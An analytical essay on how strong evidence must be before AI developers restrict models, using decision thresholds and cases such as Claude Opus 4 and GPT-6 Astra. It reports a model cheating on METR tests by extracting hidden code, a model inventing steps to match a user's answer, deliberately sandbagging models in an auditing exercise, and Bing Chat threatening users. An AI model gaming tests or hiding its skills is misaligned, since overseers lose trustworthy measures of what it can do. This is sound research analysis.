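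Buis and van Roosmalen add that every mechanism has another one underneath it. Lower blood pressure might prevent strokes because blood vessels tear less often. Someone could then ask how tearing works in cells, then in molecules, and so on down to physical laws that nobody can explain. A doctor who wants to prevent strokes can stop after the first few explanations. The two also warn that researchers can pick whichever mechanism suits their results. Even a plausible mechanism doesn't guarantee that a treatment will help, as the deaths in the heart-drug trial showed.

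Even someone who fully accepts the thesis can act without knowing the mechanism. For Williamson, establishing a claim means being highly confident that it is true and that further evidence won't call it into question. He distinguishes this from acting on the claim as a precaution, which can be appropriate if acting has only minor downsides or if failing to act could have serious ones. Most safety responses to AI models are precautions of this kind.

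### Results that may not carry over

A more practical objection is that people can't tell where an unexplained result will hold. Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, an effect in the people they studied under controlled conditions, from effectiveness, an effect in the population they want to treat. Knowing the mechanism can help them judge whether efficacy implies effectiveness.

Hill led the first randomised drug trial, which had positive results for streptomycin against tuberculosis. According to *Protocol* (2025), a plan for a review of research on face masks, he still didn't think they established that the drug was effective, because evidence about how bacteria become resistant undermined that claim. *Protocol* concludes that Hill considered explanatory evidence necessary. That is hard to reconcile with his 1965 lecture, which says that none of the nine considerations is indispensable.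 But the streptomycin case still shows that a good trial can mislead if researchers ignore what they know about mechanisms.

For AI, the explanation that would help depends on where someone wants to apply the result:

- To judge whether experts would gain as much as novices, it helps to know where the novices got stuck and how the model got them past the obstacle. Observers can record this without looking inside the model.
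- To forecast the next model, it helps to know what in training caused the gain. A one-off change of method might not produce a second gain of the same size.
- To predict success on unfamiliar tasks, it helps to know how the model solves the familiar ones.

Suppose a model finds the flaw in 40 of 50 test programs. It may have learned a general method that works about as well on new programs, or it may remember published reports of those flaws and be nearly useless on other software. An explanation of the model's internal workings could show which is true, but so could a test on 20 programs written last week. If the model finds 15 of the 20 flaws, memory is no longer a credible explanation, and the 95% interval for its success rate on similar programs is about 53% to 89%. Internal evidence is more valuable for tasks that are too dangerous for testers to try.

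Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has begun to provide such evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". At least for that prompt, then, the model was combining two facts rather than simply recalling a sentence. Similar evidence for a biology question would be some reason to expect the model to succeed on related, untested questions.

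The method gave its developers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those were short prompts to a small model, whereas a cyberattack can involve thousands of decisions. Explaining one answer also doesn't show how often the model works the same way on other prompts. And studying the model's internals cannot show whether a novice would understand its advice.

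Doubt about whether test results apply outside the test is a weak reason not to act. If testers can't explain a model's results, a low score may be as unreliable a guide to its behavior elsewhere as a high one. Someone who won't restrict a model because its high score might not apply outside the test should be equally reluctant to trust a low score.

### Where to intervene

Without an explanation, people may also act in the wrong place. Many doctors in Snow's day blamed cholera on foul air, and a city that acted on that belief might have cleared away bad smells while people went on drinking the same water. How much explanation a safety response needs depends on what the response does:

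| Response | Internal explanation | Training explanation | Path to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model or limit who can use it | Not needed | Not needed | In outline |
| Filter dangerous requests | Not needed | Not needed | In detail |
| Leave material out of the next model's training | Not needed | Needed | In outline |
| Remove one skill from a finished model | Often useful | Not needed | In detail |
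| Strengthen defences outside the model | Not needed | Not needed | In detail |

A developer can act before it can explain a capability, but its restrictions usually have to be broader. If it knows which few laboratory problems hold attackers back, it can filter requests about those problems. If it knows only that the model is alarmingly good at biology, it may have to restrict biology in general, and thousands of legitimate researchers would lose access. Better explanations are valuable partly because they help developers avoid this.

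Defences outside the model depend least on knowledge of the model. For example, companies that sell DNA can screen orders, and software owners can fix their programs faster. These measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

Interpretability might eventually let developers remove one dangerous skill and leave the rest of the model intact. Finding a part of the model that is active during a task isn't enough, because the model may have another way to do the task. Developers would have to test the altered model's behaviour, including after extra training, since someone with the weights might be able to train the skill back in. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity for a pattern that reliably accompanies dangerous use, without having to know why the two are linked.

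### Gaming that looks like skill

A high score may come from a trick, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests showed. A safety response based on METR's longest time-horizon estimate for Sol might have addressed a skill the model didn't have.

Looking inside a model can expose some cases where it seems more capable than it is. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and said they had got 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. Tracing showed that it had started from the user's answer and picked an intermediate figure to fit. Someone reading the written steps might have credited it with a calculation it hadn't done. But a tester could have caught this with less work by asking again with a different suggested answer.

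Interpretability has had more trouble with models that hide a skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of them to underperform deliberately. A second team could study the models' answers and internals and train them further, but it couldn't reliably identify which ones were underperforming on purpose. The most dependable technique was training on a single correct demonstration, which consistently restored the hidden performance without explaining it, although it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

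Gaming a test doesn't show that a model is harmless, either. Sol extracted hidden source code, which is poor evidence that it can do the programming task but direct evidence that it can find and exploit a weakness in its surroundings, and that skill is worrying in itself.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments face a similar dispute about how much they must know before regulating. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for evidence-based AI policy in an essay, arguing that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures against it.

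Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also give false comfort. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. And the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more research to delay regulation for years.

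Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because these produce the missing information. They propose 15 goals for process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully achieved only one of these goals as of February 2025, by setting up a government AI institute.

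Casper and colleagues' choice of historical examples is somewhat selective. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels were real, and people rarely remember the times when a demand for evidence prevented a pointless ban. Casper and colleagues also treat the burden of registration as a little extra paperwork, which is probably fair for registration but less so for an outside assessment that delays a release. Their central point still holds, since a regulator can't require strong evidence and also leave companies free to withhold it.

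The two sides agree more than they appear to. In 2025 most of the essay's authors, writing with others, acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also wanted research to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Uplift trials measure something close to this, and researchers can study it without understanding a model's internals.

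The remaining dispute is mainly about how strong the evidence must be for substantive rules. A compulsory pause is a substantive rule, so Casper and colleagues' case for reporting requirements doesn't by itself justify pausing development over an unexplained jump in a benchmark score. Bommasani and his co-authors suggest looking at if-then protocols, which some other policy areas already use to match particular findings to particular responses. People who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will appear next year or in ten years could still agree now on what a government should do when tests find one.

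## How much evidence a given safety response needs

An if-then protocol has to specify how strong a finding must be to trigger a response. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help criminals steal from banks by finding flaws in banking software. It is considering a one-year restriction that would let only vetted security companies use the model to search code. Whether the evidence is strong enough depends on four quantities:

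- p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability.
- L is the expected loss over the year if the model has the capability and nobody restricts it.
- r is the share of that loss that the restriction would prevent.
- C is the cost of the restriction, including the burden on legitimate users.

### The decision rule

Without the restriction, the expected loss is pL. With it, the developer and its users pay C, and the expected loss falls to (1 − r)pL. The restriction is the cheaper choice when

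C + (1 − r)pL < pL

which rearranges to

p > C / (rL)

If C is $50 million, L is $1 billion and r is one half, the threshold is 50 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. L is an average, rather than the worst case, over everything that might happen if the model has the capability, including the chance that no criminal ever uses it. It leaves out thefts that would have happened anyway.

Before any tests, the developer puts p at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. The model's benchmark score has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Later, people try to steal from a copy of a bank's system, with and without the model, and the model helps them less than the developer had feared. That result has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers p to about 7%.

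| Evidence so far | Probability of the capability | Expected cost, unrestricted | Expected cost, restricted | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $50 million | $75 million | Leave unrestricted |
| Benchmark | 14% | $136 million | $118 million | Restrict |
| Benchmark and trial | 7% | $73 million | $87 million | Lift the restriction |

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the trial provides new information. If the benchmark and the trial shared a flaw, such as both using software that the model had seen in training, the second ratio would have to account for that.

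If there is a 14% chance that the model has the capability, the developer should restrict it, even though it probably lacks the capability. People make similar choices about the weather. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces a simpler form of the rule back to 1922. In that form, the precaution prevents the whole loss and the threshold is C/L. Published estimates of that ratio include 2–5% for orchard owners and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter, so a council should grit the roads on many nights when ice probably won't form.

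Doctors use a version that includes r. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) recommend treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the harm it would prevent in someone who has the disease. They also multiply this threshold by a factor for how much the patient minds the treatment's harm compared with the disease's.

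The same evidence doesn't justify pausing all of the company's AI development for a year at a cost of $2 billion. Even if the pause prevented every theft, the threshold would be 2,000 / 1,000, or 200%, and no probability is that high. A pause might still be worthwhile because it would reduce many other threats at once. At a probability of 14%, eliminating this threat is worth at most $136 million, so a pause would have to eliminate about 15 separate threats of this size to cover its cost.

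### Inductive risk

The decision rule separates the probability that a claim is true from the probability needed to act on it. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can estimate the first without also judging the second.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Showing that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should take stronger evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set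 it off. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that nobody can say how serious a mistake would be without knowing what people will do with the hypothesis. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet make their own decisions.

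Weather forecasts provide some support for this. In one of Richardson's examples, a yes-or-no rain forecast was useful only to people whose ratio of cost to loss was between about 0.2 and 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of people because each could act at their own threshold, although these forecasts also drew on many runs of the weather model instead of one. A developer that announces only whether its model has crossed a capability threshold issues a yes-or-no forecast. A bank with cheap precautions might want to act at a probability of 3%, but it can't tell from the announcement whether the probability is 1% or 9%.

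Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 14% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 14%, which requires the same kind of judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that Rudner's objection was among the most serious difficulties for his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, defends Rudner's side with a more practical argument. Long before scientists have a probability to report, they choose methods, classify ambiguous data and interpret the results. Any of these choices could be mistaken, and decision-makers may never hear about them.

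Her example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study with 50 female rats at each dose, those on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more liver tumours than untreated rats. Some scientists inferred that there was a safe dose. But if the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would be too small to reveal it. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. If there is no safe dose, the looser rules protected people too little, and if there is one, the stricter rules were needlessly strict. A stricter standard for statistical significance reduces false alarms but makes a study miss more real effects. Reducing both errors takes a better study, such as one with more rats.

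AI testers make similar choices. They decide how long to spend on elicitation, whether a vague answer counts as dangerous, and how to score a run in which the model cheated. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending only on how it scored cheating. A tester's "14%" therefore reflects some view about which errors are worse.

Douglas is probably right that testers can't avoid such judgements, since nobody can hand a regulator every ambiguous transcript. But Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because testers can report a probability and show how it changes when they make the main choices differently. In *Values in Science*, Douglas gives a further reason for testers to take care. Other people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes.

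The consequences of an error should affect only how much evidence people demand. Douglas stresses that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it. A developer can reasonably ask for more evidence before an expensive pause than before a cheap filter, but the expense of a pause is not evidence that the model is harmless.

### The value of another test

The developer in the bank example can run the trial before deciding, rather than rely on the benchmark alone. Suppose the trial shows little help from the model in 40% of cases where the model has the capability and in 80% of cases where it doesn't. The ratio for that result is 40 to 80, or 0.5, as used above. The other possible result is that the model clearly helps, and its ratio is 60 to 20, or 3.

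If the probability that the model has the capability starts at 14%, there is about a 75% chance that the trial will find that the model provides little help. That result would lower the probability to 7%, and the developer would lift the restriction. Otherwise the probability would rise to 32% and the restriction would stay. If the result arrived immediately, the year's expected cost would fall from $118 million to $108 million, so the trial is worth up to $10 million, about five times what the Active Site trial cost. A perfect test would be worth $43 million, because it would save the $50 million cost of the restriction whenever the model lacked the capability.

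A test is useful to a decision only if some result could change it. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses this principle to set two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between. For a $2 million trial in the bank example, the thresholds are about 4% and 17%. That range would be wider if the trial were more accurate and narrower if it were more expensive.

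A developer that waits for more evidence still has to decide whether to restrict the model in the meantime. If the real trial takes three months, the expected cost over that period is about $34 million without the restriction and $30 million with it. The developer should therefore restrict the model while it runs the trial.

Delay also reduces the trial's value. After three months, only nine months of the year remain to use the result, so its value falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. If a new model will replace this one a month after the trial ends, the result is worth less than $1 million for this decision, and the trial no longer pays for itself unless it also helps with decisions about the next model.

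### Steps that nobody can reverse

The developer can lift the restriction at 7% partly because it can reimpose it later, which it couldn't do if it published the model's weights.

Suppose the danger will last three years, and after the first year a much better test will settle whether the model has the capability. If the model is closed and the test finds the capability, the developer can restore the restriction for the remaining two years. The restriction prevents $500 million of thefts a year and costs $50 million a year, so restoring it saves $900 million. If the weights are public, the developer can't restore the restriction. At a 7% chance that the model has the capability, losing that option costs $63 million on average. Publishing the weights would have to bring at least that much more benefit than a closed release, so a probability low enough to justify lifting a restriction may still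 be too high to justify publishing the weights.

Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on someone learning something during the delay. If the better test were never going to happen, the $66 million would disappear, but the expected thefts would remain.

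Publishing a model's weights also lowers r, because users can then remove the safeguards cheaply and a built-in filter prevents only a small share of the loss. If r is 2% instead of 50%, a filter that costs $50 million has a threshold of 250% and is never worth building. The developer's main choice is therefore whether to publish the weights at all. After publication, banks and governments can only strengthen defences outside the model.

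A trial release to a few hundred vetted users can be a compromise between full release and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a limited payment to learn more before making the larger decision. The paper also cautions that staged decisions contain a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, limited losses until then, and a meaningful choice to make. A developer that says it can always tighten its safeguards may not meet the first condition, because once thousands of customers have built products on an unrestricted model, removing features could be so expensive that the company won't do it.

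Delay can have irreversible effects too. Criminals won't return money they steal during the delay, and a company that pauses may lose staff or a technical lead it can't recover. The developer has to compare what it could undo after each choice, rather than assume that waiting keeps every option open.

### Graded responses and safety margins

Developers usually have more than two choices. The table adds two responses to the bank example, again with invented numbers.

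| Response for one year | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Beats doing nothing above | Beats the next milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor users more closely | $2 million | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Restrict code searching | $50 million | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| Withhold the model | $300 million | 90% | 33% | 63% |
| Pause all development | $2 billion | 100% | Never | Never |

The last column, which divides the extra cost of each response by the extra loss it prevents, is the better guide. At a probability of 40%, restricting the model has a total expected cost of $250 million, compared with $340 million for withholding it, so restriction is the better choice even though withholding also improves on the $400 million expected cost of doing nothing. The table also changes what the developer should do after the trial. At 7%, it should replace the restriction with closer monitoring, which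 is still slightly better than doing nothing.

A developer that sets its thresholds in advance usually has to express them as test scores, and it may want a safety margin. Suppose experts think a model would become dangerous at a score of about 80%. After release, users might find prompts that add ten points, and further training might add eight before the next round of tests. To respond in time, the developer should act at about 62%. Google DeepMind took this approach in an early version of its safety framework. It aimed to test again whenever effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown sixfold, and to set "early warning" scores low enough that a model wouldn't reach a dangerous level between tests.

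A margin can be applied twice for the same worry. If the tester's 14% already allows for better prompts and further training, there is no reason to lower the 10% threshold to allow for them again. An excessive margin also keeps harmless models under restrictions for longer.

Safeguards take time to build, which is a separate reason to start early. In his essay for METR, Righetti distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when they need to work reliably. He writes that recent filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a worrying trial result may have to delay its release or release without them.

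Suppose the bank restriction depends on a filter that takes six months and $5 million to build. If the trial raises the probability to 32%, going without the filter for those six months costs about $55 million more than having it. Building it early is worthwhile if the chance of such a result is above about 8%. Righetti adds that early use gives developers time to reduce false alarms. That would lower C, and so reduce the evidence needed to justify later restrictions.

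### Burdens of proof

A burden of proof determines who has to produce evidence and what happens if they don't. Under the decision rule, someone who wants the model restricted has to show that the probability that it has the capability is above 10%, and someone who wants it unrestricted has to show that the probability is below 10%. Neither has to establish for certain whether the model has the capability.

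Requiring more certainty than this, whether of danger or of safety, makes sense only if the restriction has a different cost. With the same L and r, requiring 95% confidence in the danger before restricting the model makes sense only if the restriction costs $475 million. Requiring less than a 1% chance of danger before leaving the model unrestricted makes sense only if the restriction costs $5 million. Reaching 95% confidence also takes much stronger evidence than reaching 10%. Starting from 5%, it takes a likelihood ratio of 361 rather than 2.1.

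A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability may therefore have good grounds for a filter but not for a pause. Righetti expects a high bar for establishing that models are dangerous, now that benchmarks no longer provide a clear "no". That seems right for pauses and other very burdensome responses, but reversible responses that impose little burden need much less evidence.

Developers are usually in the best position to produce the evidence, because they have the model, the staff and early access. Whether they produce it depends partly on whether models are restricted by default. If a model is unrestricted until someone proves it dangerous, its developer has little commercial reason to run a test that could only lead to a restriction. If a model is restricted until its developer shows that it is safe enough, the developer has a reason to test, but also a reason to choose a test that even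 dangerous models would pass. A clean result from such a test should not lift the restriction, so a regulator would also need to see the test's results on positive controls, which are models known to have the dangerous capability.

There is also a case for having someone other than the developer set the threshold. Suppose the developer would pay the whole cost of the restriction but only a twentieth of the losses from theft, perhaps through lawsuits. Its own L is then $50 million and its threshold is 50 / (0.5 × 50), or 200%, so it would lose money by restricting the model even if it were certain of the danger.

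### When the probabilities are guesses

Anyone who has to decide whether to release a model can't entirely avoid the question of how large p is, though critics can object that nobody knows whether it is 5% or 1%. Jeffrey notes that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified. But given the same costs and losses, a developer that leaves the model unrestricted is still acting as if p were below 10%.

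The decision also requires less precision than the objection suggests. After a benchmark result with a likelihood ratio of 3, everyone who started above 3.6% ends up above the 10% threshold, so someone who started at 4% and someone who started at 30% should agree to restrict the model. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to rL, so doubling both the cost and the loss leaves it the same.

This answer is only partial, because someone who started at a probability of 1% ends up at about 3% and should disagree that the restriction is worthwhile. The size of the loss, L, may also be more uncertain than the probability. If L could be anywhere from a third of $1 billion to $3 billion, the probability threshold could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. At a probability of 14%, the restriction is worthwhile only if L is above about $730 million. Better research on who would misuse the model,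 and how much they could steal, might therefore improve the decision more than another benchmark would.

Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on a tenth of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain, and Richardson explains that people can correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. Nobody can check and correct forecasts of catastrophes this way, but people can do so for forecasts of uplift trial results. The forecasts for the Active Site trial were far too high. After several such trials, developers would know roughly how much to adjust the forecasts.

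### When the possible loss is enormous

If L is $10 trillion, the threshold for the $50 million restriction falls to one in 100,000. Hardly anyone could show that a capability is less likely than that, so a large enough imagined disaster can seem to justify any precaution. Jeffrey discusses arguments with this structure, including Pascal's wager, in which the possible reward for believing in God is so great that even a small chance of it justifies belief.

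Using L correctly removes part of the problem. L is the expected loss if the capability is present, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster adds only $1 billion to it. Anyone who claims a larger L has to explain, step by step, why the disaster is that likely once a model has the capability. Similarly, if a pause had a tiny chance of handing the lead to a reckless rival who then caused the same disaster, that chance would count against the pause in the same way.

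The minimax strategy ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey considers it much too cautious as a general policy, because it treats nature as an opponent who arranges the worst case. He thinks maximum caution is sometimes wise but admits that he can't say when. Misuse may be one such case, since criminals look for the weakest point, and banks have good reason to plan for the attack that would hurt them most. But no opponent chooses whether the model has the capability, so minimax is a poor reason to assume that it does.

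A more moderate approach is to give large losses extra weight. The cost-loss rule assumes that only the long-run average matters, which is reasonable for a council that grits its roads every winter but less so for a disaster that could happen only once. Djulbegovic and colleagues' factor for patients' preferences can supply the extra weight. Someone who thinks a dollar of theft is twice as bad as a dollar of lost business should halve the threshold, to 5%, and would keep the restriction after the trial. Other people can dispute the factor of two, which is harder to do when someone appeals to catastrophe without giving a number.

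### The victims of precaution

Restrictions can also hurt people. A filter on biology questions might delay a treatment, and nobody will ever know which patients earlier treatment would have saved. Douglas observes that when a disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, weaker evidence is often enough to justify using a new treatment. By the same reasoning, keeping a model from researchers working on such a disease should require stronger evidence of danger.

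The calculation should include these harms, which can reverse its result. In the bank example, the restriction might stop banks' own programmers from finding flaws before criminals do. Suppose this leads to an extra $200 million of thefts if the model has the capability. If it lacks the capability, the programmers lose nothing, because the model couldn't have found the flaws for them. The restriction then prevents a net loss of $300 million instead of $500 million, so the threshold rises to 50 / 300, or about 17%, and the developer's 14% no longer justifies the restriction.

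The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. A restriction that saves wealthy banks $60 million and costs small software companies $50 million satisfies the rule, but the software companies might reasonably object. Estimating p more accurately wouldn't settle whether they should bear that cost or the banks should compensate them, because that is a question of fairness.

Changing the response can sometimes avoid the conflict. If the developer quickly vetted the banks' programmers and gave most of them access, the extra thefts might fall from $200 million to $50 million. The threshold would then be about 11%, and the restriction would be worthwhile again on the same evidence.

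## How developers have acted on uncertain test results

Developers rarely publish figures like those in the bank example. When they announce a decision, they usually say that a model has reached a capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that they can't rule it out. The evidence behind these statements varied widely across four decisions from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Date | Developer's conclusion | Main response |
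|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Can't rule out significant help with known weapons | Biology filters and stronger security |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | No definitive evidence of High biology capability, but treated as High | Biology filters and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Has reached Critical in cybersecurity | Limits on who can use its full cyber abilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Falls short of the novel-weapons threshold | No additional level of safeguards |

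### Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic matched its capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had applied the second level or lower to every model before Claude Opus 4. The third, ASL-3, was for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also had to apply the higher level if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

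Part of the evidence came from a small planning trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
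|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The statistics support that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are already 95% intervals, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8. For the smaller Sonnet 4, the upper end is about 2.5 on the first reading and 3.0 on the second, so only the second range includes 2.8.

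The trial was poorly suited to showing that Opus 4 was dangerous. Ho and Berg had noticed that five times the internet group's score of 25% would be 125%. If 100% was the maximum, the ratio would have been only 4 even if everyone with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan. The threshold of 5 could be reached only if the internet group scored 20% or less. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means the difference between the two scores.

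Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and a plan can earn most of the marks while failing at an essential step, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. Anthropic called written trials much weaker proxies for the real world, since they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the persistence of a real attacker.

The other tests pointed in different directions:

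- On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% was supposed to rule the threshold out and a score above 80% to rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one (its best of five attempts) and 72% on the other.
- On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic's threshold was the experts' average score. Opus 4 passed it, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released at the second level.
- Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days. They reported substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon, and also critical errors that would have stopped many actors.

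Anthropic's testers wrote up these results, a second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy made the decision. They considered the best score that any version of the model had reached during training, which guards against a weak final test.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for protecting Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. The company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice at running them. It also observed that models take longer to evaluate as they get closer to a threshold. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

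Anthropic's response was much narrower than a pause. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked each request and answer and blocked a small range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to stop long, multi-step assistance rather than requests for single well-known facts. It paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, monitored conversations afterwards, and exempted some vetted organisations from particular blocks. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights, which are very large.

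Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. A more awkward case is Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without ASL-3. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, inside the range that was supposed to require further evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in mark, but ruling out a capability requires a score below the rule-out mark, which was 50%.

Other evidence supported clearing Sonnet 4, including its smaller effect in the planning trial and the specialists' view that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4. The decision may well have been right, but it doesn't follow from the thresholds Anthropic had set. Zach Stein-Perlman complained about this kind of gap between scores and conclusions in his 2025 essay on developers' evaluation reports.

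### OpenAI's two ratings

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and use software to carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards it added included two monitors. A fast model picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked them for dangerous content.

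The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, and it suits a response like a filter, which imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. But it made the label less informative. Once OpenAI applies "High" both to models that have the capability and to models that might have it, an outsider can't tell from the label whether the company thinks the probability is 15% or 90%. Reporting the probability, as Jeffrey advised, would have solved this.

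OpenAI also didn't say what would count as definitive evidence. A novice completing the whole dangerous task would, but nobody can run that test. If no feasible test could be definitive, readers can learn very little from the phrase about how close the model was.

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra was much more direct. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and at the start of September it concluded that Astra had reached it. By then the model had found previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI released a public version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities.

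People could still dispute that response, since a rating of Critical sounds like a reason not to release a model at all. Whether restricted access is an adequate safeguard depends on how hard the refusals are to get around, and outsiders can't judge that from the rating. Evidence this direct also tends to come late. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face in July, so a developer that waits for a demonstration may first see the capability in an accident.

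A demonstration of this kind is unlikely in biology before an actual attack. A model can look for flaws in a bank's software with the bank's permission, and the bank can then fix them, but there is no equivalent for a pathogen. A developer that required the same quality of evidence in both fields would act on cybersecurity risks but wait indefinitely to act on biological ones, even though the worst outcomes in biology may be worse.

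### Mythos and the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

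Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had come to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, and did so again for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

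According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview results, the model struggled to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones, was poorly calibrated about its own hypotheses, and preferred complicated plans to practical ones. More than a dozen experts who tested it rated its uplift at a median of 2 out of 4. They thought it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights.

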